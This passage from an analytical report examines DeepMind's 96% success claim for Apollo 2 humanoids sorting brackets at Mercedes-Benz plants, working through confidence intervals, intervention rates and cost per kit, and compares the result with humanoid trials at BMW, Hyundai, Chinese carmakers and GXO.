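With one retry allowed, the success rate reaches 96% when p, the chance of success on a single attempt, is only 80%. With two retries, p can be as low as 66%. A robot that drops one bracket in five could therefore have the same reported success rate as one that drops one in 25. It would be slower, but it might still suit a plant with time to spare.

The success rate also depends on how DeepMind counted attempts in which a person helped. If a technician freed a jammed bracket and the robot then finished the job, DeepMind could have counted the attempt as a success, counted it as a failure or left it out. Test teams often discard attempts that went wrong for reasons they consider external, such as a lost network connection. If a robot succeeds 931 times in 1,000 attempts and the team discards 30 of the failures, the rate rises from 93.1% to 96.0%, although a plant would still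 have to deal with those 30 stops.

An invented example shows how much the definition of success can change the result. A robot fills 400 trays with ten brackets each. Its first attempt fails for 160 brackets, spread over 120 trays. The robot corrects 120 of these failures itself. A person corrects another 28, in 26 trays, and nobody notices the last 12, which are in ten other trays.

| What counts as a success | Successes | Success rate |
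|---|---|---|
| A tray with every bracket right on the first attempt | 280 of 400 | 70% |
| A correct tray that needed no help | 364 of 400 | 91% |
| A bracket right on the first attempt | 3,840 of 4,000 | 96% |
| A correct tray, with or without help | 390 of 400 | 97.5% |
| A correct bracket that needed no help, retries included | 3,960 of 4,000 | 99% |
| A correct bracket, with or without help | 3,988 of 4,000 | 99.7% |

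All six rates accurately describe the same work. An engineer improving the grasp would look at the third rate, and the assembly line manager would look at the fourth. Whoever assigns workers to the station needs the second.

### How much chance could be involved

Even with a clear definition, a success rate from a short test is only an estimate. Statisticians express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The Wilson interval works well for rates close to 100%. For a measured rate p̂ from n attempts, its limits are

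[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Result | 95% interval for the success rate | The same interval as failures |
|---|---|---|
| 48 of 50 | 87% to 99% | 1% to 13% |
| 96 of 100 | 90% to 98% | 2% to 10% |
| 960 of 1,000 | 95% to 97% | 3% to 5% |

The failures column shows why 50 attempts are too few to judge whether a robot is reliable enough for a plant. The true failure rate could be one in seven or one in 90, and a robot with the higher rate would need much more supervision. A rounded success rate of 96% could come from as few as 23 attempts, with 22 successes.

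DeepMind may well have had far more data than that. If each bracket takes 30 seconds, 50 attempts take 25 minutes and 1,000 take a little over eight hours. One robot working a full shift at each plant would therefore have made almost 2,000 attempts. If the robots worked for days, sampling error is a minor concern, and publishing the number of attempts would have strengthened the claim.

The intervals also assume independent attempts, and a thousand picks from the same few bins under the same lamps contain less information than a thousand picks in varied conditions. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by

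1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of attempts in each group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For 20 bins with 50 picks each and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 5.9. The 1,000 picks are then worth about 170 independent ones, and the interval widens to 92% to 98%.

Selective reporting is harder to correct for. A robot with a true success rate of 92% has about a 23% chance of scoring 96% or better in a run of 50 attempts. If a team makes five such runs and publishes the best, the chance rises to 72%. Nothing suggests that DeepMind picked its best run, but a company can rule this out by fixing the number of attempts in advance and announcing it.

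A combined figure can also hide a difference between the plants. If the robots made 800 attempts in one plant and 200 in the other, success rates of 99% and 84% would give a combined rate of 96%. Mercedes-Benz would probably want to keep the robots running in the first plant and find out what was wrong in the second.

### How often a person would have to help

At 96%, a robot fails on average once in 25 attempts. If an attempt takes t seconds and succeeds with probability p, the average time between failures is

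t / (1 − p).

If the robot takes t = 30 seconds per bracket, it fails on average once every 30 / 0.04 = 750 seconds, or 12.5 minutes. The 30 seconds are an assumption. At 10 seconds per bracket, it would fail about every four minutes, and at one minute per bracket, every 25 minutes. A faster robot therefore needs more help per hour at the same success rate, but not more per bracket.

Suppose that every failure stops the robot and that a person takes two minutes to walk over, clear the problem and restart it.

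| Success rate | Average time between failures | Failures in eight hours of robot work | A person's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 12.5 minutes | 38 | 77 minutes |
| 99% | 50 minutes | 10 | 19 minutes |
| 99.9% | 8 hours 20 minutes | 1 | 2 minutes |

At 96%, one person could look after at most seven robots, and fewer in practice, because two robots will often stop at the same time. The interruptions might be a bigger problem than the time they take. Someone who has to attend to a robot every 15 minutes can hardly do another job properly, so the plant may have to assign a person to the robots full-time.

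Few failures should actually need a person, though, if the robot can tell that something has gone wrong. Consider a robot that gets 96% of brackets right on the first attempt. When it detects a failure, it tries once more, and if it detects a second failure it calls someone. The second attempt succeeds only 80% of the time, because a bracket that was awkward once tends to stay awkward. For every 1,000 brackets, the outcome depends on how many failures the robot detects:

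| Share of failures detected | Calls for help | Wrong or empty slots that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 22 |
| 90% | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| 99% | 7.8 | 0.5 |

With 90% detection, the robot calls for help about every 80 minutes instead of every 12.5. Someone who also has other work could manage that.

The robot that detects only half of its failures requests help least often and sends the most errors to the line, so a low number of interventions is a good sign only if the count of errors that reached the line is also low.

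### A dropped bracket and a wrong one

The failed 4% could all be brackets that slipped back into the bin, which would delay the robot only slightly. A bracket on the floor is worse, because someone has to pick it up before a person steps on it or a cart runs over it.

At the other extreme, every failure could be a wrong bracket in a finished tray. With three brackets to a car, as in the earlier example, and independent errors, the share of cars with at least one wrong bracket would be

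1 − 0.96³ = 11.5%,

or about one in nine. On a line that builds a car a minute, a worker would run into the problem every nine minutes or so. If each case stopped the line for 25 seconds, the line would stand still for about 23 minutes in an eight-hour shift. No carmaker would accept that, yet this robot and the one that only drops brackets into the bin have the same success rate.

Carmakers usually count their suppliers' defects in parts per million. A 4% failure rate equals 40,000 per million, but only errors that leave the preparation area are comparable to supplier defects. If the robot and a final check together caught 99 of every 100 failures, 400 per million would remain. That is still far from perfect, but it is a problem of ordinary size that a plant could reduce with a scale or a second camera.

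### The argument about the missing 4%

When the result came out, an online commenter quoted by 智东西 argued that 96% may look good in a test, but the remaining 4% of errors is what matters on an assembly line. Abel also considers a 4% failure rate significant in car production, but says this is why DeepMind presents the work as a proof of concept and not as a deployment.

Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, told Ars Technica that closing the remaining gap is a "steep road". Going from 96% to 99.9% means eliminating 39 out of every 40 failures. Engineers tend to fix the common causes first, because they see them often enough to understand them, which leaves a long list of rare ones. A robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time and needs 30 seconds per attempt would have to work around the clock for almost five weeks to produce 100 failures to learn from.

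Engineers can get some of the improvement without a better grasp. They can add reliable checks and retries, and they can also have a person handle a bracket that the robot often fails to pick. Suppose 40 of 1,000 picks fail, and 25 of those failures involve one bracket that accounts for a tenth of the picks. Giving that bracket to a person would raise the robot's success rate from 96% to 98.3%.

The commenter's objection is therefore valid against the view that 96% proves the robots are ready for regular production. It is weaker against DeepMind's claim that a humanoid with a general model can do this job on a real line at all, because a robot that succeeds 24 times out of 25 clearly can. If each attempt was one bracket, even 87%, the bottom of the interval for 50 attempts, would support that claim.

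The trial was a proof of concept, which excuses the failures but does not explain why DeepMind withheld the number of attempts or the definition of success. The partners must have known both to calculate the percentage. These details matter more for an early test than for a finished product, because engineers use early tests to decide what to work on next.

### What a good test report would contain

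*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), by Hadas Kress-Gazit and other robotics researchers, also criticises papers in their field that give a success rate with little or no information on the number of runs, the starting conditions or the criteria for success. It recommends describing the conditions explicitly, adding other measures to the success rate, analysing the results statistically and describing the failures in words.

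For the Mercedes-Benz trial, the conditions would include the number of different brackets, how full the bins were at the start and whether the containers had shaped slots. The robot's time per bracket would be the most useful additional measure, followed by the number and length of interventions. A description of the failures could be as simple as a count of drops, tangles, wrong brackets, misplaced brackets and stops, which would take someone an afternoon for 40 failures.

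A buyer also cares more about the lowest plausible success rate than the middle estimate. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024), Joseph Vincent and colleagues developed a way to calculate a minimum level of performance from a small number of robot trials, guaranteed at a chosen level of confidence. If a robot succeeds in 96 of 100 attempts, its true success rate is at least about 91%, with 95% confidence. The guarantee covers only conditions like those in the test, so a new bracket or a different plant would need new trials.

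Very high reliability takes a long time to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a team needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure, which takes 25 hours at 30 seconds each. Showing less than one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts, or 250 hours. Each failure makes the test longer. A short demonstration therefore can't establish that a robot is ready for a production line, even without failures.

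A comparison between the robots and the plants' own pickers could follow the procedure in the Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), which compared control models in blind, randomised trials. Randomising keeps one model from getting the easier starting positions, and blinding prevents the evaluators' expectations from affecting the scores.

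In Sindelfingen or Kecskemét, a computer could randomly assign each tray to a robot or a human picker, and an inspector could check the contents without knowing which had filled it. If pickers made one error per 1,000 brackets and robots made three, the test would need about 8,000 brackets from each group to detect the difference reliably. At 30 seconds per bracket, one robot could pick 8,000 in a little over eight shifts.

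## Humanoids in other factories and warehouses

Other companies have tested humanoids in car plants and warehouses, in some cases for months, and a few robots do paid work, but they are still rare. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), a review of the industry on an investment site, cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the Chinese robotic-hand maker LinkerBot. He told Bloomberg that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, but only a few thousand were actually working. Most of the others went into entertainment.

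### Figure's robots at BMW

The best-documented humanoid work in a car plant took place in 2025 at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure 02, a humanoid from the Californian company Figure, took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robot handled over 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours of running time and helped to build over 30,000 X3 cars. BMW Group later published the same totals.

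Figure says the project lasted 11 months, but 1,250 hours is only 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 working weeks, which fits its statement that the robots ran daily for six months. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that there were two robots. They probably took turns, since Fortune reported in April 2025 that, according to BMW, only one robot was loading parts at any given time. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, had given the impression of a larger operation.

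Figure set three targets for the job. The robot had 84 seconds to complete a cycle of three parts, including 37 seconds for the loading itself. In each shift, it had to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and nobody should have to pause or reset it. It had about two seconds to place a part to within five millimetres. Press reports sometimes present the 99% target as a result, but neither Figure nor BMW has published the actual accuracy. They also haven't published the number of interventions, although Figure writes that it logged every one.

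The totals allow a rough check on speed. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, and the average cycle took

1,250 × 3,600 / 30,000 = 150 seconds of running time.

That is almost twice the 84-second target. The robot may have spent much of the extra time waiting for the next car, in which case it could still have met the target whenever there was work to do. It averaged 240 cycles a shift, so it could fail in only two of them and still meet the accuracy target.

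Figure also estimates that the robots took 1.2 million steps, or about 40 per cycle, so they evidently had to walk from the racks to the fixture.

The forearm broke down more often than any other part of the robot. It had to fit three degrees of freedom into a small space that heated up easily, and a circuit board inside it relayed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. Figure removed the board and its moving cables in its next model, Figure 03, and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the computer. Figure does not give the number of failures, but knowing which part failed most is still useful to a buyer. DeepMind and Apptronik have published nothing comparable about Apollo 2.

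BMW found that the move from the laboratory to the plant went faster than expected, much as Apptronik's Cardenas reported for the Mercedes-Benz line. But BMW had chosen a favourable place to start, a body shop that was already highly automated and whose staff had long experience of introducing new machines.

In 2026 BMW gave Figure 03 a job that closely resembles the one in Sindelfingen and Kecskemét. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot sorts them into a sequencing trolley, which an automated vehicle takes to the line (Torka, *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*).

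Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* describes the robot placing thin-walled parts in individual slots, shifting its feet to extend its reach, and pulling the heavy trolley along. Figure argues that a fixed arm could not do all of these tasks. That is true of a single arm, but BMW already has automated vehicles that could move the trolley.

Figure calls the work a "first demonstration". *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*, in Automotive Logistics, reports that BMW was still validating the application. The robot can work for four to five hours before it has to charge, when a second one can take over. BMW would not say how many robots it might eventually use. Neither company has published a success rate for this job or the number of trolleys filled, so they have disclosed less than DeepMind, which gave only its 96% figure.

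BMW's trial in Leipzig is at an earlier stage. BMW wants to use AEON, a wheeled humanoid from Hexagon Robotics in Zürich, to assemble high-voltage batteries and make components. According to BMWBlog, Hexagon advertises that AEON can learn a task from 20 demonstrations. BMW first tried it in the plant in December 2025. In June 2026, Hexagon Robotics' *New milestone with BMW Group* (2026) announced that AEON had begun production tasks while its training continued, but battery assembly had not yet moved from a separate development area into the factory. Hexagon named more autonomy as a goal for the next phase, which suggests that people still helped a good deal. Hexagon expected to have AEON in production by the end of the year, but gave no running time or success rate.

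BMW has explained how it decides whether to continue with a robot. It assesses the robot on paper, tests it on real BMW jobs in the manufacturer's laboratory, tries it briefly in a plant, and only then starts a pilot. The Mercedes-Benz trial falls somewhere in the last two stages.

### Atlas at Hyundai

Hyundai, which controls the robot maker Boston Dynamics, also plans to start with parts sequencing. In January 2026 it announced that the Atlas humanoid would begin this work in 2028 at its Metaplant, a car factory near Savannah, Georgia, and move on to assembling components by 2030. The American television programme 60 Minutes had just shown an Atlas at the factory practising on roof racks, which it sorted for the line without human control. Hyundai gave no success rate for this demonstration.

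Hyundai has better access to its robot maker than Mercedes-Benz has to Apptronik, but it still allowed about two years before its robots start regular work. Boston Dynamics plans to use Gemini Robotics models on Atlas, so DeepMind's work on the bracket job could also help Hyundai, a competitor of Mercedes-Benz.

### Chinese makers in car plants

UBTech, based in Shenzhen, has tested its Walker S humanoids with several Chinese carmakers, including BYD, Nio and Zeekr. The robots carried boxes, sorted parts and checked quality. In January 2026 Michael Tam, UBTech's chief brand officer, told the Financial Times that the newer Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes. The company was aiming for 80% by 2027.

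Tam's figure is an unusually frank comparison with people, but it measures output, not accuracy. A robot that makes no mistakes but takes twice as long as a person is 50% as productive, while a faster robot that drops every tenth box could score higher.

Nexithon Technologies describes a more precise result from another Chinese maker, PIABOT. Its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks on a seat-belt component in an eight-hour trial without an error, and the time per component fell from 18 seconds to 12.9. These figures are consistent, since 2,283 tasks in eight hours is one every 12.6 seconds, so the robot can hardly have paused. If the tasks were independent, the result shows with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 760 would fail under the same conditions. That is much stronger evidence of reliability than 96%, but it covers only one repetitive task on one day. It is also unclear whether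 the parts arrived loose or in fixed positions, which would greatly affect the difficulty.

China also leads in volume. Helen Fang, an analyst at HSBC, expects the country to ship about three times as many humanoids in 2026 as in 2025. Fang estimates that factories account for about half of the demand, government and private programmes for 30%, and exhibitions and demonstrations for 20%. Total sales are therefore a poor measure of how much work the robots do.

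### Digit's paid work

Digit, a two-legged robot from the American company Agility Robotics, has the longest record of paid work. The logistics company GXO (2024) announced a multi-year contract for Digit in June 2024, after a proof of concept in late 2023. The robots move plastic boxes called totes in a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) describes the job as moving totes between mobile robots and conveyors, which is far easier for the hands than bin picking.

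EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026) reports that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes there by October 2026, and that GXO was planning to use it at two more American sites from early 2027. Agility had already announced the same 100,000 figure in November 2025, so the current total must be higher. Moving 100,000 totes in the 17 months up to Agility's announcement works out to about 270 per working day for the whole site.

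Agility puts Digit's accuracy at GXO at about 98% "while on-task", which excludes time when the robot is out of action. A robot that is out of action for a quarter of its shift and handles 98% of totes correctly the rest of the time would complete only 73.5% of its planned work. Nexithon Technologies notes that nobody has published how many totes a robot moves per hour, how much of the time it is available or how often a person has to help.

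Agility is now a listed company, so outsiders know more about its business than about Apptronik's or Figure's. It reported nine customer sites and more than 65,000 operating hours, but only $1.8 million in sales in 2025 (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Nexithon Technologies describes the nine as committed sites and finds only one, Flowery Branch, where a customer has confirmed the work. The robot counts are also small. Agility's slides list three at GXO and eight at Schaeffler, a German supplier of car parts, though Schaeffler itself counts three. Toyota's Canadian subsidiary has ordered seven.

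In the first half of 2026 Agility's revenue was $174,362. It plans to charge about $8,500 a month for its next model, a price at which that revenue would pay for between three and four robots for those six months. Older contracts may have different prices, but the comparison suggests there is little paid work. A successful trial at Mercedes-Benz could also lead to only a small deployment. GXO went from a proof of concept to a paid contract in about half a year, but more than two years later it still had three Digits.

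### GXO's agreement with Apptronik

On 12 November 2026, two days after DeepMind published the Mercedes-Benz result, GXO and Apptronik announced a plan for up to 1,000 Apollo robots over four years. 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026) describes the plan as a letter of intent, which is weaker than an order. The companies will start testing Apollo in working warehouses in 2027, on jobs such as picking, packing, sorting and moving boxes. Robotics & Automation News reports that each use must meet jointly agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations before the wider rollout, which would begin in North America in late 2027. The targets are not public, and GXO may never take more than a few robots if Apollo misses them.

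The two companies have worked together since 2024. They have tried Apollo on more than 50 logistics tasks at Robot Park and completed a pilot in the United States in 2026. 商傳媒 also reports that Apollo reached 96% of human efficiency in warehouse tests such as kitting. Robotics & Automation News does not mention this figure, which is close enough to the Mercedes-Benz success rate that someone may have confused the two. Even if the figure is correct, it compares Apollo's speed or output with a person's, so it does not confirm the result from the car plants.

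Koetsier (2026), in *GXO Doubles Down On Humanoids*, counts more than 45 humanoid pilots at GXO, which also uses robots from Agility and Reflex Robotics. GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said that humanoids have not yet paid for themselves and probably won't for a couple of years. Testing robots from several makers at once lets GXO drop those that perform poorly.

GXO would pay for the robots as a service rather than buy them. Apptronik has not published its prices, but Agility's terms for Digit show how such an arrangement divides the risk. A service customer pays a $25,000 deployment fee and then about $102,000 a year, while Agility owns and maintains the robot. A customer who buys Digit pays about $200,000 for the robot, $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance.

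If the robot proves unsuitable and the customer gives up after one year, the service will have cost $127,000 and the purchase $256,000, less the robot's resale value. Over five years, the service costs more, at $535,000 compared with $400,000. In effect, the customer pays up to $135,000 extra for the right to return a robot that does not work well, if the contract allows early termination. A fixed term of several years, like the one in GXO's first contract for Digit, removes part of that protection.

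Apptronik is already developing a successor to Apollo 2, so a company that buys one could soon own an outdated machine. A company that pays for a service instead can ask for the new model. Under a service contract, the maker also has to cover the repairs if a forearm keeps breaking, as it did in Spartanburg.

A customer who pays a flat monthly fee still bears the risk of poor performance, because a slow robot costs as much as a fast one. If the fee is charged per correctly filled container, the maker earns less when the robot is slow or makes mistakes. Neither fee automatically covers the damage from an error. If a wrong bracket stopped the line at Sindelfingen, the lost production could cost far more than the robot's fee for that day, and Mercedes-Benz would bear the loss unless the contract made Apptronik liable.

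Under the service model, the maker also has to pay to build the robots long before the fees cover their cost, and Agility used up about $100 million in cash in 2025. Customers avoid the risk of owning a bad robot, but they rely on a young company and could lose the software updates and maintenance the robots need if it runs out of money.

### Comparing the results

| Robot and site | Task | Did it work alone? | Running time | Published measure | Status |
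|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Mercedes-Benz | Sorting brackets into containers in line order | Reportedly, but no count of interventions | Unknown | 96% success | Proof of concept |
| Figure 02, BMW Spartanburg | Loading sheet metal for welding | Yes, but no count of interventions | Over 1,250 hours | Over 90,000 parts; 99% accuracy only as a target | Completed pilot |
| Figure 03, BMW Spartanburg | Sorting parts into a sequencing trolley | No count of interventions | Unknown | None | Test |
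| AEON, BMW Leipzig | First production tasks; battery assembly in preparation | Probably only in part | Unknown | None | Pilot |
| Atlas, Hyundai in Georgia | Sequencing parts | Yes, in a demonstration | Regular work planned from 2028 | None | Demonstration |
| Walker S2, UBTech's customers | Stacking boxes, checking quality | Unclear | Varies by site | 30% to 50% of a person's productivity | Trials and sales |
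| G2, PIABOT | Handling a seat-belt component | Unclear | Eight hours | 2,283 tasks without an error | Trial |
| Digit, GXO in Georgia | Moving totes | No count of interventions | Since 2024, hours for the site unknown | Over 100,000 totes; about 98% accuracy "while on-task" | Paid work |

These percentages are not a sound basis for ranking the robots. Figure's 99% was a goal for cycles of three parts, and a robot that just met it would place 99.7% of single parts correctly. DeepMind's 96%, if it is a rate per bracket, corresponds to about 88% for groups of three. The apparent three-point gap between the two robots therefore depends partly on what each company counted.

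The tasks differ even more than the definitions. Digit can drop a tote and pick it up again with little damage, while a misplaced part on a welding fixture can spoil a car body. Loose brackets are harder to grasp than totes or parts in a rack. A robot that scores 96% on a hard task may be more capable than one that scores 98% on an easy task, but a plant could still prefer the second because it needs less help.

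The totals of 90,000 parts at BMW and 100,000 totes at GXO show that the robots ran for a long time, but not that they worked well, since a robot with a technician beside it all day could reach the same numbers.

In this record, the Mercedes-Benz trial is the only humanoid sequencing job in a car plant with a published success rate. It involved two plants and used a control model from an AI laboratory that supplies several robot makers. Figure develops both its robot and its control model, so success at BMW is little evidence of whether a carmaker could use the same model on another robot.

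BMW and Figure have published much more about endurance. Over their 1,250 hours, wear exposed a weak forearm, and Figure defined a good cycle in advance. PIABOT reported the number of tasks and the time for each, but DeepMind gave neither with its 96% result. The most informative comparison would be between Apollo 2 and Figure 03, because they do nearly the same job for two German carmakers.

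## Speed, cost and jobs

A robot that always picks the right bracket could still be too slow or too expensive for a car plant. Apollo 2's speed and running costs are not public, so any judgement about regular use depends on estimates.

### Keeping up with the line

A robot's cycle time for kitting is the time it takes to fill one kit, and the line uses up one kit per takt time. If a kit holds k brackets and the robot needs t seconds for each, a plant with takt time T needs

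k × t / (T × a)

robots. Here a is availability, the share of planned time in which a robot actually works. With five brackets per kit, 30 seconds per bracket, a takt time of 60 seconds and 80% availability, the result is 3.1, so the plant has to install four robots. A person who takes ten seconds per bracket could keep up alone.

A reserve of finished trays can supply the line when the robots stop briefly, but it will run out if they are always slower than the line. If the line uses 60 trays an hour and the robots fill 55, a reserve of 20 lasts four hours.

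The robots could catch up at night. If the line runs for 16 hours a day and the robots for 22, each kit can take 37% longer and the robots will still keep up. But the plant then has to store about 260 trays by morning, and a late change to the order of the cars could put many of the trays out of sequence.

### Batteries, repairs and orders

*Humanoid robots*, an article by the management consultancy McKinsey, reports that most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while shifts last eight to twelve. McKinsey considers the battery the main obstacle to longer running hours, which it says could be solved by swapping batteries within minutes or charging quickly during planned breaks. At a Schaeffler car-parts factory in South Carolina, Agility's Digit works two four-hour shifts and recharges in between.

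Stops also reduce availability. Engineers calculate it as

a = average time between stops / (average time between stops + average time to fix one).

In the earlier example of a 96% success rate without retries, the robot stops every 12.5 minutes and waits two minutes for help, which gives it an availability of 86%. Breakdowns are rarer but can cause as much downtime. If a hand fails once in 100 working hours and a technician replaces it in four, availability is 96%. If the plant has to send the hand away and loses 32 working hours, availability falls to 76%. Keeping spare hands in stock could therefore help a plant more than a slightly better grasp. McKinsey recommends joints or whole limbs that a technician can swap quickly.

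The robots also need a dependable link to the manufacturing execution system, the software that tracks each car through the plant, to receive the current sequence and report which tray belongs to which car. People need to be able to take over if the link fails, so the plant may have to keep its pick-to-light lamps and enough staff who know the job.

### The cost of a correct kit

A simple formula combines most of these factors:

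cost per correct kit = (R + H) / (N × q),

where R is the hourly cost of the robot, H the hourly cost of the people who support it, N the number of kits it attempts per hour and q the share it gets right.

This example assumes Apollo 2 costs $8,500 a month, the price Agility plans to charge for its next Digit. Over 4,000 working hours a year, or two shifts a day, that is $25.50 an hour. The other figures are also assumptions. A German car worker costs the employer $60 an hour, and one worker looks after ten robots, which adds $6 an hour per robot. Each kit has five brackets. The robot takes 30 seconds per bracket and gets 96% of kits right, while a human picker takes ten seconds and gets 99.9% right. That makes the robot a third as fast as the picker, near the bottom of the 30% to 50% range that UBTech gave for its Walker S2.

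The robot fills 24 kits an hour and the picker 72, so a correct kit costs

robot: (25.50 + 6) / (24 × 0.96) = $1.37
picker: 60 / (72 × 0.999) = $0.83.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which matter most:

| Change | Robot's cost per correct kit |
|---|---|
| None | $1.37 |
| 20 seconds per bracket instead of 30 | $0.91 |
| 10 seconds per bracket, the same as the picker | $0.46 |
| Half the monthly price | $0.81 |
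| One shift a day instead of two | $2.47 |
| One person for 50 robots instead of ten | $1.16 |
| 99.9% of kits correct | $1.31 |
| 82% of kits correct, as with 96% per bracket | $1.61 |

Speed has the largest effect on cost, followed by the robot's price and the hours it works. The robot matches the picker's cost at about 18 seconds per bracket. Raising the share of correct kits from 96% to 99.9% directly saves only five cents, although fewer failures would also reduce the need for human support.

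The formula leaves out the cost of wrong kits that reach the line. In the earlier example, a 25-second stop wasted 42 minutes of working time, which costs about $42 at $60 an hour. If every wrong kit from the robot caused such a stop, the stops would add $1.74 to the cost of each correct kit, more than the robot and its support add together. If a check caught 99% of the wrong kits, the rest would add less than two cents. A plant should therefore make sure the final check works before trying to speed up the robot.

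Whether the robot pays for itself also depends on local wages. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says an entry-level job at the Schaeffler factory pays $20 an hour. At that labour cost, a kit costs 28 cents when a person picks it and $1.19 when the robot does. Hungarian wages are well below German ones, so the same robot is more likely to pay for itself in Sindelfingen than in Kecskemét.

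### What humanoids cost now and later

Estimates of the price vary widely, partly because some refer to prototypes and others to future mass production.

McKinsey estimates the product cost of current prototypes at $150,000 to $500,000 and expects that it must fall to $20,000 to $50,000 for humanoids to compete with human labour in most industries. The investment bank William Blair puts the current cost at about $100,000 and expects it to fall to $20,000 to $30,000 at scale. It says operating costs could drop below $10 an hour by the early 2030s. AK Europa's *Der Aufstieg der Roboter* (2026), a policy paper from the Austrian Chamber of Labour, gives about €14,000 as the lowest price for Chinese models and cites the consultancy Roland Berger's estimate of a future cost of about €2 per robot-hour.

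The cheapest robots cannot substitute for Apollo 2. McKinsey notes that the humanoids the Chinese company Unitree sells for under $10,000 have limited safety features and can carry almost nothing.

An estimate of €2 an hour requires very favourable conditions. A €25,000 robot that works 5,000 hours a year for five years costs €1 an hour to buy, which leaves €1 for electricity, repairs, software and support. Agility currently charges buyers $36,000 a year for software and maintenance alone, or $7.20 an hour at the same 5,000 hours a year.

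Agility's own figure for Digit, $10 to $25 an hour, also depends on long hours. At $8,500 a month, a robot would cost $11.64 an hour if it never stopped, and $51 an hour if it worked eight hours a day, 250 days a year. Schaeffler may pay less than $8,500 a month, but it could reach the low end of Agility's range only with a much cheaper contract or nearly continuous work.

The robot's working life is the least certain part of these calculations. If a $150,000 robot works 4,000 hours a year, its purchase price comes to $7.50 an hour if it lasts five years and $18.75 if it lasts two. Digit's paid work at GXO began only in 2024, and no humanoid is yet known to have done five years of regular factory work.

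### The dispute over the human shape

Many robotics engineers doubt that factories need humanoids. In *Humanoids won’t scale on factory floors until costs drop*, Shaun Edwards (2026) argues that the technology is mostly ready but specialised machines are a better investment. He writes that the best humanoid demonstrations in parcel sorting reach about 1,000 picks an hour, compared with 1,300 to nearly 3,000 for specialised robots. A plant busy enough to keep an expensive humanoid working around the clock could spend the same money on equipment that does more.

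Edwards is chief technology officer of Plus One Robotics, which develops parcel-handling technology, so he has a commercial interest in the comparison. His figures also come from an easier job than kitting, since a parcel robot can usually drop its load on a belt. But 1,000 picks an hour is one every 3.6 seconds, which suggests that a humanoid's arms can move much faster than they need to in the example, which allows 30 seconds per bracket. Most of those 30 seconds would probably be spent finding and grasping the right part, then checking the result.

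Werner Kraus, who heads automation and robotics research at the Fraunhofer IPA institute in Stuttgart, sees more potential. In a statement published by the German science news service idw, he called the combination of changing location and flexible gripping "gamechanging" because it can automate tasks in existing plants with little integration work. Participants in a study that Kraus co-edited were more cautious, expecting humanoids to start with jobs where precision, stability and speed matter less, such as carrying boxes. Kitting needs more precision than carrying boxes, so the 96% is evidence in the humanoids' favour.

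Makers of humanoids argue that one machine can do several jobs that would otherwise need separate equipment. Figure, for example, makes this argument about its work at BMW. This could save money where each job is small. Suppose four stations each have 1,000 hours of work a year, and a fixed robot cell costs $30,000 a year. Four cells cost $120,000, while one humanoid at $8,500 a month costs $102,000 and could in principle do all 4,000 hours. If one station has enough work for two full shifts, a single fixed cell is far cheaper than a humanoid. The argument also assumes that the four stations don't all need the robot at once, which is hard to arrange on a line that uses a kit every minute.

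Kraus's argument applies to any robot that can move and grip, with or without legs. Makers have partly accepted this point. AEON and one version of Apollo 2 have human-like arms and a torso but move on wheels.

Another argument for humanoids is that they can share what they learn. A BMW manager quoted by the South Tyrolean news site stol.it said that once staff have taught one robot a task, all of them can do it. This is an advantage over training people one at a time, but it comes from the software, so a fleet of identical fixed arms with the same control model would have it too.

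Edwards doesn't rule out humanoids in the long run. He expects large production volumes to bring the price down and thinks Tesla, with its experience of mass production, will lead the market. If prices fell to McKinsey's target range, the extra cost of unused joints would matter much less.

### What people still do

In the trial, the robots took over picking and placing. People would still have to replace empty bins with full ones and take finished trays to the line, unless the plant automated those steps separately. Assembly workers still fit the brackets to the cars. This often means reaching into the car's body, lining up holes and feeling whether a clip has engaged, and none of the reports describes the robots trying it.

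The robots also create new work. Someone has to free jammed brackets, replace worn fingertips and decide what to do with a tray that fails its check. When an engineer changes a bracket, someone has to record new demonstrations and test the robot again. Production workers in Berlin already did some of this work when they taught the earlier Apollo by teleoperation.

How good these jobs are depends on how the plant organises them. A picker who learns to train robots and analyse their failures gains a skill, but a person who walks between ten machines pulling brackets apart has a more fragmented job than before. Edwards prefers supervisors who step in only for unusual cases and thinks one person can look after 50 or more robots. If each intervention takes two minutes, one person can look after 50 robots only if each robot needs help at most once every 100 minutes. At 30 seconds per bracket, that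 is once every 200 brackets.

At the Schaeffler factory, the worker who used to carry the parts became a supervisor. That is a good outcome for that worker, but most workers can't make the same move if the robots are to save labour. In the cost example, 30 robots do the work of ten pickers and need three people to look after them, so the other seven need different jobs, inside the plant or elsewhere. If one person could look after 50 robots, nine of the ten would need different jobs.

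### What Mercedes-Benz and the unions say

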